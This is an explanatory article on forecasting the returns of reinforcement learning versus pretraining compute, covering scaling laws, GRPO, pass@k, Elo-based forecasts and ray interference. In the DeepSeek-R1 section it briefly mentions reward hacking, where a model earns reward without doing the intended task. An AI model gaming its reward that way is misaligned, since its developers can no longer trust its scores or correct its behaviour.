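# Why reinforcement learning returns are harder to predict than pretraining returns

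## What are training returns, and what would make them predictable?

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous fixed body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For both stages, developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps, or in GPU-hours, each of which is one hour of work by one specialised chip.

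The return on that compute is how much a specified measure improves with a specified increase in compute. A return is predictable if someone can forecast the measure at a large budget, within a stated error, from runs at smaller budgets. Researchers have made such forecasts for pretraining since about 2020, with real but imperfect success. Forecasts for RL have a shorter and more mixed record.

### Pretraining loss and its scaling laws

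The usual measure in pretraining is cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the reported figure is the average over many positions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

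*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, provided that nothing else is the bottleneck. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. The shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) hardly mattered, so forecasters can use small models that aren't exact miniatures of the large one. As loss on the training text fell, loss on other kinds of text fell with it, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant.

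Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a single formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because earlier words never fully determine the next one. The term with N is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the term with D is the extra loss from training it on finite data.

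*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from one of Hoffmann's plots and refitted the formula, giving better coefficients to use here: E = 1.817, a = 482, α = 0.348, b = 2085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the two penalties add up to 0.356 and the predicted loss is 2.173. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the penalties fall to 0.157 and the loss to 1.974. Training compute is roughly 6ND, since each token takes about 2N operations in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass. This step therefore uses a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.20 nats. Another hundredfold increase would lower it by about 0.09.

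The formula can also be used to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which used the same compute as the earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and beat it on a large range of tasks. Kaplan's power laws were smooth but had led to poor planning advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

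As compute budgets rise, parameters and training tokens should still grow about equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), where the fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal. With the refitted values, that power is about −0.025, so a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio by only about a tenth.

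Pretraining is the favourable case, but its scaling laws are less solid than their reputation. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published coefficients. Those coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit and Chinchilla itself both point to 20. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues criticise both founding papers for not validating their predictions at larger scales. That seems a little harsh on Hoffmann's team, although Chinchilla tested a division of compute rather than a numerical forecast of loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested such forecasts on Hoffmann's own data and found that they got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the forecast runs widened. *What Scales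 in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law at all.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In RL the training material comes from an environment: a source of tasks with its own rules, possible actions and way of checking results. For mathematics that can be as plain as a list of questions with known answers. For a coding agent it might be a software project, a terminal and a suite of tests. One turn of the loop goes like this:

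1. The training system draws a task from the environment and gives it to the model as a prompt.
2. The model, which in this setting researchers call the policy, produces several rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or last action.
3. A verifier checks each rollout, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the tests.
4. The verdict becomes a number, the reward. Often it is simply 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
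5. An algorithm changes the parameters so that the better-scoring rollouts become more probable, and the loop starts again with the changed model.

Rollout length is the size of an attempt, in tokens for a mathematics problem and often in actions for an agent.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a run in unusual detail. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining into RL. At each of 10,400 training steps, it produced 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Fixed rules set the reward, giving equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as judge on these tasks because it had found that such judges are vulnerable to reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant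 to measure. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

At step 8,200 of that run, DeepSeek raised the cap on rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the accuracy and the length of the rollouts jumped. Nobody could have predicted that jump by fitting a curve to the first 8,000 steps.

### One update by hand

DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central idea is to grade each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. The grade, known as the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

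$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes 8 rollouts on one problem and 2 of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero because the two larger positive ones balance the six smaller negative ones.

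Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, whether the token was a decisive step or a filler word. The update raises the probability of tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for tokens in the other six. Clipping and a penalty keep the update from going too far. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model produced the rollout. With the common setting of 0.2, a token in a correct rollout stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1.2, and a token in a wrong rollout stops once it falls below 0.8. The penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

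Because the grading is relative, a correct answer counts for more when fewer of the other rollouts succeed. If only 1 of the 8 rollouts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all 8 had succeeded, or none had, every reward would have equaled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. The model would then have learned nothing from the problem on that turn, although the 8 rollouts would still have used compute.

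### Measuring what the run bought

Researchers usually report RL results as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The standard way to estimate pass@k for larger k, given in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k of the n samples includes at least one correct one.

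$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the group above, with n = 8 and c = 2, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and this method gives values that are too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k, so a serious evaluation should use many more than 8 samples.

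The choice of k in pass@k can greatly change the size of the return. If a model solves each problem in a set a quarter of the time, and training raises that to every time, its pass@1 rises from 0.25 to 1, but its pass@16 rises only from 0.99 to 1. Whether the return was large or almost zero depends on which metric the developer cares about, and curve-fitting can't settle that.

### Three things to forecast

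Zheng and colleagues write that before starting a large run, a developer needs to know what performance to expect from the budget, how to divide the budget, and which hyperparameters are best. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much data goes into each update).

For pretraining, Hoffmann's formula covers both performance and how to divide compute between model size (N) and training tokens (D). An RL budget can be used in more ways: a larger model, more prompts per update, more rollouts per prompt, longer rollouts or more updates. RL performance is also measured differently, by a pass rate that cannot rise above 100%. Partly for that reason, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit RL runs with an S-shaped curve, which levels off, instead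 of a power law. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes the RL laws as messier and more bespoke than pretraining laws, both in their form and in what they measure.

Zheng and colleagues successfully forecast hyperparameters for game-playing agents rather than language models. They fitted power laws for the best learning rate and batch size on runs of up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs, then tried the predicted settings at 10¹⁷ FLOPs. In the game Craftax, these settings gave a mean episode reward of 63.46, 2% below the 64.76 from the best combination in an exhaustive search. This result doesn't show whether the reward itself was easy to forecast, since a developer can have a good answer to one of the three questions and a bad answer to another.

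### Low returns and unpredictable returns

People who are disappointed with RL tend to confuse the complaint that it yields little with the complaint that nobody can predict what it will yield. A hypothetical example shows the difference. Two runs start at the same accuracy, and their developers measure it each time the compute doubles.

| GPU-hours | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
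| 2,000 | 41% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 42% | 51% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 68% |

Run 1 gains only one percentage point per doubling of GPU-hours, but it does so steadily, so 44% is an easy forecast for 16,000 GPU-hours. Run 2 gains more but is harder to forecast. A straight line fitted to its results rises 8 percentage points per doubling and gives a forecast of 73.5%, but the results scatter so widely around the line that an ordinary 80% prediction interval runs from about 55% to 92%.

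Run 2 is the better purchase because even the low end of its interval is above any result expected from Run 1, but its result is too uncertain to promise in advance. A developer who needs 70% for a product to be worth releasing can rule out Run 1, but can only find out whether Run 2 will reach 70% by paying for more of it.

Pretraining resembles Run 1 more than its fame suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in Kaplan's laws each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. The laws were valuable to planners because further doublings kept producing these small gains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on one competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is a high return, but a single result can't show whether returns are predictable without a forecast made beforehand. The two gains also can't be compared directly, because one is measured in nats of loss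 and the other in percentage points of accuracy.

### Why planners care

When RL was a small part of training, a wrong prediction of its returns wasted little compute. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These increases don't show what share of total training compute went to RL, because pretraining compute may have changed too. For scale, ten times DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL compute would equal 37.5% of its pretraining compute.

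Budgets of that size leave little room for trial and error. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that it is typically feasible to do a large pretraining run only once, so the settings have to come from smaller experiments. The same is true of a large RL run, but Khatri and colleagues found a further risk, which is that a method that does better at a small budget can do worse at a large one. Picking the winner of a small comparison therefore isn't safe without some idea of where each curve is heading. Finding that out also takes a lot of compute. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times what DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL had used, and on newer chips.

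## Why does a pretraining loss curve extrapolate more easily than a reward curve?

Pretraining loss averages a huge number of small predictions about a fixed body of text. A reward curve tracks the policy's own attempts, scored on a scale that someone devised. Extrapolating a curve to a larger budget works only if whatever drives the curve continues as before, and there are several reasons to doubt that in RL.

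### Where the training data come from

In pretraining, the developer chooses the training text before the run starts. A run ten times longer uses more of the same collection, and what the model learns doesn't affect which text comes next. In RL, each update changes the policy that generates the rollouts for the next update. By step 5,000, a coding agent may be practising repairs that it never got far enough to attempt at step 500. Zheng and colleagues give this dependence as a reason RL may follow different scaling laws from pretraining.

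The coupling between a policy and its training data does the most harm when the policy is weak. If a model in pretraining gives the correct next token a probability of 1%, the text still supplies that token, and the model gets a strong correction. If an RL policy has a 1% chance of taking the right action, it has to sample that action before the reward can reinforce it, which happens in only about 1 attempt in 100.

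### What the numbers mean

Cross-entropy has the same meaning on any text. A fall of 0.69 nats per token means that the model gives the correct tokens, on geometric average, twice the probability it gave before. Reward has no fixed unit like this.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates the problem with Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooting game. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20, so the learning curve is uneven. Rescoring the same games with a bonus of 50 for reaching the end would change the curve's shape, even though the agent had played no differently.

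Reward can also hide partial progress. Pretraining scores every token, while many RL tasks give a single score at the end. In CoinRun, another of Hilton's games, the agent gets 10 points if it collects the coin at the end of the level and nothing otherwise. An agent that falls at the last obstacle scores the same as one that falls at the first. Its reward can stay flat for a long time while it gets better at the early obstacles, and the flat stretch gives a forecaster no clue about when the rise will come. (Long tasks make this worse, because errors compound over many steps.)

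Averaging over many tasks softens the jumps, since they don't all come at once. This may partly explain why researchers have managed to fit smooth S-shaped curves to language models' pass rates.

### Measuring performance in compute

Hilton and colleagues dealt with uneven rewards by replacing reward with intrinsic performance. A policy's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to reach its average reward with any model in the same family, regardless of size. Suppose averaging 10 points in Starpilot takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and averaging 15 takes at least 1.3 × 10¹⁵. A policy that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 1.3 × 10¹⁵, however much compute its own training used. The jump from 10 to 15 points becomes a 30% increase in intrinsic performance.

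On this scale, the learning curves followed a formula much like the one for pretraining:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{\gamma}} + \frac{b}{E^{\delta}}$$

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted for each environment. Once they left out an early stretch of training, the formula held in three games from the Procgen set, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits.

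Hilton and colleagues estimated that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.40–0.65 in the Procgen games and about 0.76 in Dota 2, compared with about 0.50 for language pretraining. They didn't trust the exact exponents, partly because RL learning curves are noisy and partly because they had not done a separate training run for each compute budget, with its own learning-rate schedule.

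But a developer can't use intrinsic performance to predict the score that more compute will produce. For the best-sized model, ten times the compute gives ten times the intrinsic performance by definition. Converting intrinsic performance back into a score is only possible if a training run has already reached that level. Hilton and colleagues say they can't extrapolate to unseen levels of performance without a "natural" metric, meaning one that happens to vary smoothly with compute.

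They found one for CoinRun, the ratio of failures to successes. In the game's easy mode, this ratio fell in proportion to compute to the power 0.40, so ten times the compute multiplies it by about 0.4. An agent that succeeds in 80% of games has a ratio of 0.25. Under this law, a tenfold increase in compute would lower the ratio to about 0.10, a success rate of 91%. In Dota 2, a standard skill rating also worked, except at the highest levels. They offered no such metric for Starpilot.

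### A league of agents

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took up the problem with Elo, the rating system from chess. Starpilot and Craftax are single-player games, so the researchers had to invent the matches. They set aside 1,024 instances of each game for evaluation and had every trained agent play them. They then compared the agents in pairs. On each instance, the agent with the higher score won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. This gave a win rate for every pair, and a statistical model (Bradley–Terry) turned the win rates into ratings. On the standard Elo scale, the chance that agent i beats agent j is

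$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

where R is an agent's rating. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero. Elo removes the arbitrary size of the reward, because beating a rival by one point counts the same as beating it by fifty.

The agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an algorithm in which one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates the reward to come. Actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely. At each of five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the researchers trained models of several sizes, with ten random seeds for each. They fitted a parabola to Elo against the logarithm of model size and took its peak as the best Elo for that budget. Then they drew a straight line through the five peaks, with Elo on one axis and the logarithm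 of compute on the other. For Starpilot the line was

$$\text{Elo} = 241 \log_{10} C - 3186$$

where C is compute in FLOPs. Each tenfold increase in compute should therefore add 241 points, enough for the new agent to beat the old one on 80% of instances. In Craftax the gain was 224 points, or a win rate of 78%.

Zheng and colleagues tested both lines at 10 and 100 times the largest budget they had used for fitting.

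| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.84 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.37 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.34 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.44 |

The last column compares an agent with the forecast rating to the actual agent. In the first row, the forecast agent would win 55.84% of the time, whereas an exact forecast would give 50%.

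These are good forecasts for RL, but the misses at 10¹⁹ FLOPs are larger than they look. Each agent fell about 80 points short, which is a third of the gain the line predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. Each therefore scored only what the line predicts for less than half the compute. Craftax is more concerning, because the model whose size the researchers had chosen in advance gained 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, while the line implies 224. The line may be starting to bend, or the chosen size may have been wrong at 10¹⁹, where the researchers trained only one size.

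The same kind of line did much worse with mean episode reward (an episode is one play of the game). In Starpilot it fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax it didn't even fit the small runs, and its error at 10¹⁸ was huge. So a straight line suits Elo better than it suits episode reward. A curve that levels off might still predict episode reward, but Zheng and colleagues didn't try one.

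Elo is more regular but also less meaningful, because a rating describes an agent's standing within one league and, as Zheng and colleagues concede, has no direct connection to the task. The large Craftax run scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, against a previous best of 20.6%, though it used far more experience (135 billion frames against 4 billion). The Elo line predicted that the agent would beat the smaller ones, but not what it would score on the benchmark.

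### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

The Craftax fits began at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and below that budget the trend was less orderly. When Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes, the larger model did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. A developer who looked only at the first two budgets would have concluded that extra compute favours small models.

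The researchers conjecture that the cause is a rule of Craftax. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is always open, so fighting earns reward but isn't necessary to advance. The door is in the middle of a mountain, surrounded by stone, so reaching it is harder than defeating an enemy.

In their account, the agent first learns to fight. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, nearly all its progress comes from fighting better, and the larger model has more capacity for that. Around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the agent learns to get through the door, which earns more reward, and it stops fighting on the way. Because the new skill replaces the old one, the agent can reuse the capacity that fighting had taken up and has little need for a larger network. The smaller model now has an advantage because it uses less compute per frame and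 so trains on more frames with the same compute.

The agents' achievement records are consistent with this explanation. At 10¹⁴ FLOPs, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon behind the door, but at 3 × 10¹⁴ they were entering it while avoiding fights. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by changing the rule and rerunning the experiment.

Nothing quite like this happens to a model learning from a fixed text, because the text still contains its old examples after the model has mastered them. The model has to keep those skills while it adds new ones.

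### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues note that the Craftax reversal resembles ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues described in *Ray Interference* (2019). Ray interference can occur only if improving the network on one part of a task makes it worse at another, and if the amount the agent learns about a part depends on how well it already does that part.

Schaul and colleagues worked out the simplest case exactly. An agent faces one of two situations and picks one of two actions. The reward is 1 if the action suits the situation and 0 if it doesn't. J₁ and J₂ are the agent's chances of choosing correctly in each situation. One parameter affects both situations, and it pushes them in opposite directions. Under a basic RL algorithm, the chances change at these rates:

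$$\dot{J}_1 = 2p_1^2 - p_1p_2, \qquad \dot{J}_2 = 2p_2^2 - p_1p_2, \qquad \text{where } p_k = J_k(1-J_k)$$

Suppose the agent starts at J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5. Then p₁ is 0.09 and p₂ is 0.25, so J₂ rises at a rate of 0.1025 while J₁ falls at 0.0063, and the agent gets worse at the situation it most needs to learn. Under these equations, J₁ dips to about 0.08 and is only back to about 0.10 when J₂ reaches 0.90. By then the total reward is rising at 0.016, a sixth of its initial rate. Someone looking at the curve would think training was nearly finished, although the agent still fails nine times in ten in the first situation.

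Supervised learning, in which the agent sees the correct action each time, behaves differently from RL even with the same network, conflict and starting point. J₁ rises at 0.117 and J₂ at 0.025, so the weaker skill improves faster. Schaul and colleagues prove that this version has no plateaus. The strength of the learning signal for each situation is proportional to 1 − J in supervised learning and to J(1 − J) in RL, where the agent has to choose the right action before it can learn from it.

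With eight situations instead of two, most learning curves rose in steps as the agent mastered one situation at a time. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. When a curve has this shape, a forecast from small runs will be too low if the runs stopped on a plateau and too high if they stopped during a climb.

It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Schaul and colleagues argue that ray interference is likely in RL agents that learn from their own behaviour, but only hypothesise that it explains plateaus in Atari games such as *Ms. Pac-Man*. They also note that plateaus don't occur everywhere in RL, and that other researchers had found similar ones in simple networks trained by supervised learning. The link to Craftax is weaker still, because the theory predicts stalled progress and doesn't directly predict which model size should perform best.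 Zheng and colleagues take the reversal as a reason to doubt that one scaling law could cover every RL environment. That conclusion seems right even if their explanation of the reversal is wrong.

### From loss to benchmark scores

It is fairer to compare RL rewards with a pretrained model's benchmark scores than with its pretraining loss. Developers lower the loss to get a model that can answer questions and write code, and how a benchmark is scored is as much a designer's choice as a reward is.

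A pretraining loss curve also takes work to extrapolate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With only 4 hyperparameter combinations at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, separate samples of runs gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, which eventually dominates any long forecast. Tuning did get easier with scale, as the share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

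Benchmark scores often don't improve smoothly as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, models pretrained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models pretrained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code. But some of the irregularity came from the experiments rather than the tasks. One task showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too close together, and a trend appeared in a set with a wider range of losses.

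Better methods have recovered some of the lost predictability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and forecast accuracy straight from compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, the first increase raises its score to 71% and the second to 84%.

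The Apple team fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on budgets up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, forecasts that first predicted the loss and then used it to predict benchmark scores missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct law, because errors in the first step grew in the second.

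This success is compatible with the 39% finding because Krajewski and colleagues kept one training recipe, held the data mixture fixed within each fit, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. When they trained on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics was no better than chance. Pretraining still has an advantage when both methods have to forecast task scores, because a pretraining team can hold its data fixed while it scales up. An RL team can fix only the environment, since its training data are rollouts that change with the policy.

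Another approach is to use a finer measure than pass or fail. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran expert solutions through a model and recorded how well its predictions matched the expert's choice at each token. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely tokens. A model can improve on this measure long before it solves any problems.

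One study used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a pretraining run to forecast accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. The average makes the method look slightly better than it was, since it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact.

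*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to continue a model's accuracy curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped law.

All of these forecasts become less useful once further training begins. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can shift benchmark scores substantially, so models with similar pretraining compute can score very differently. Token-level measures may still help at that stage. Patel and colleagues tracked them through the later training of a reasoning model and extrapolated the curves to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of 3.8% of each measure's range. The measures also largely tracked benchmark accuracy. This was a short extrapolation on a single model, but it suggests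 that progress after pretraining can look fairly smooth when the measure gives credit for partial success.

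## How well can a reinforcement learning run be forecast on its own training tasks?

A reinforcement learning run can be forecast fairly well on its own training tasks if it stays stable and its performance curve has already begun to level off when the forecast is made. The best evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who developed a recipe (a combination of algorithm and settings) called ScaleRL. They tested their forecasts on held-out problems from the same source as the training problems. This is the easiest case to forecast because the gains don't have to carry over to other tasks.

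### The curve and its parameters

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems. After every 100 updates, the model attempted each one 16 times, and its average pass rate became one point on the curve. They also trained Llama 4 Scout (listed as 17B×16), a larger mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

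To the points from each run they fitted an S-shaped law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀. The efficiency exponent, B, sets how steeply the curve rises towards A.

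For the standard ScaleRL run, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. On that curve, the model makes half of its eventual gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000. With the same midpoint but B = 1, it would make only 76% by 8,000 GPU-hours and 86% by 16,000.

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. The pass rate climbs quickly in this period, and in less stable runs it can stall or fluctuate before settling into a pattern. Leaving this period out made little difference for the stable runs, but the choice of formula made a large difference. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to their longest run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved, when fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when fitted to data from 5,000 to 50,000. The S-shaped law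 predicted 0.645 in both cases, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

The two formulas are almost identical when C is far above C_mid. At small C, the S-shaped curve levels off at R₀ while the power law falls towards minus infinity, so a power law that has to fit the early points gets the later ones wrong.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

The researchers tested the law by fitting it to the first part of a run, extending the curve, and comparing it with the results of further training. The last two columns below are calculated from the fitted parameters.

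| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Forecast to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain at end of fit | Share at end of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard settings | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8B, larger batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

In all three cases, the later measurements lay close to the extended curve. For the longest run, fitting the curve to all 100,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 50,000 raised the ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655 and lowered B from 1.70 to 1.56.

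But little improvement was left to forecast. Over the second 50,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve rises by less than 5% of the total gain, which is at most about 3 percentage points whatever the starting pass rate was. A forecast of no further change would have missed by no more than that. The extrapolations were also short, reaching only two to three times the fitted compute, whereas Zheng and colleagues extended their Elo lines by factors of 10 and 100.

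The test still had a real chance of failing, because an RL run can collapse instead of holding its plateau, as several recipes in the same study did. A developer who can tell at 50,000 GPU-hours that the next 50,000 will add 2 or 3 points can decide to use them for something else. The result doesn't establish that anyone could have estimated the ceiling from the steep early part of the curve.

To measure how much a fitted ceiling varies by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained the standard recipe three times. The ceiling, A, varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. Three runs are few for estimating a spread, but the margin is useful when reading their comparisons. If two recipes have fitted ceilings of 0.595 and 0.610, for example, the difference is too small to show which is better. The margin is also about as large as the improvement the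 standard curve predicts between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, if the starting pass rate was around 0.30.

A joint run on mathematics and code tested whether the law holds for a mixture of tasks. The researchers fitted a separate curve to performance on the held-out problems of each kind, and later measurements again stayed close to both curves.

| Curve | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
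| Mathematics, trained alone | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Mathematics, trained with code | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Code, trained with mathematics | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

The ceiling for mathematics hardly changed, given the margin of error. The code curve reaches half of its gain sooner than the mathematics curve, at 1,675 GPU-hours against 2,896, but takes longer to reach 90% of it, at about 12,600 GPU-hours against about 8,500, because its B is lower. A forecaster who tracked only the average of the two would be fitting a single S-curve to the sum of two, and a change in the mixture would change that sum. Khatri and colleagues call the result preliminary and leave other mixtures to future work.

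### When the ceiling can't be identified

All of these forecasts began well past the midpoint of the curve. Earlier in a run, curves with very different ceilings can fit the same points. In a made-up example, a run starts at R₀ = 0.30, with C in thousands of GPU-hours. One forecaster fits a curve with A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 4, and another fits one with A = 0.80, B = 0.826 and C_mid = 11.16.

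| C (thousand GPU-hours) | Ceiling 0.60 | Ceiling 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.397 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.516 |
| 16 | 0.540 | 0.587 |
| 64 | 0.582 | 0.704 |

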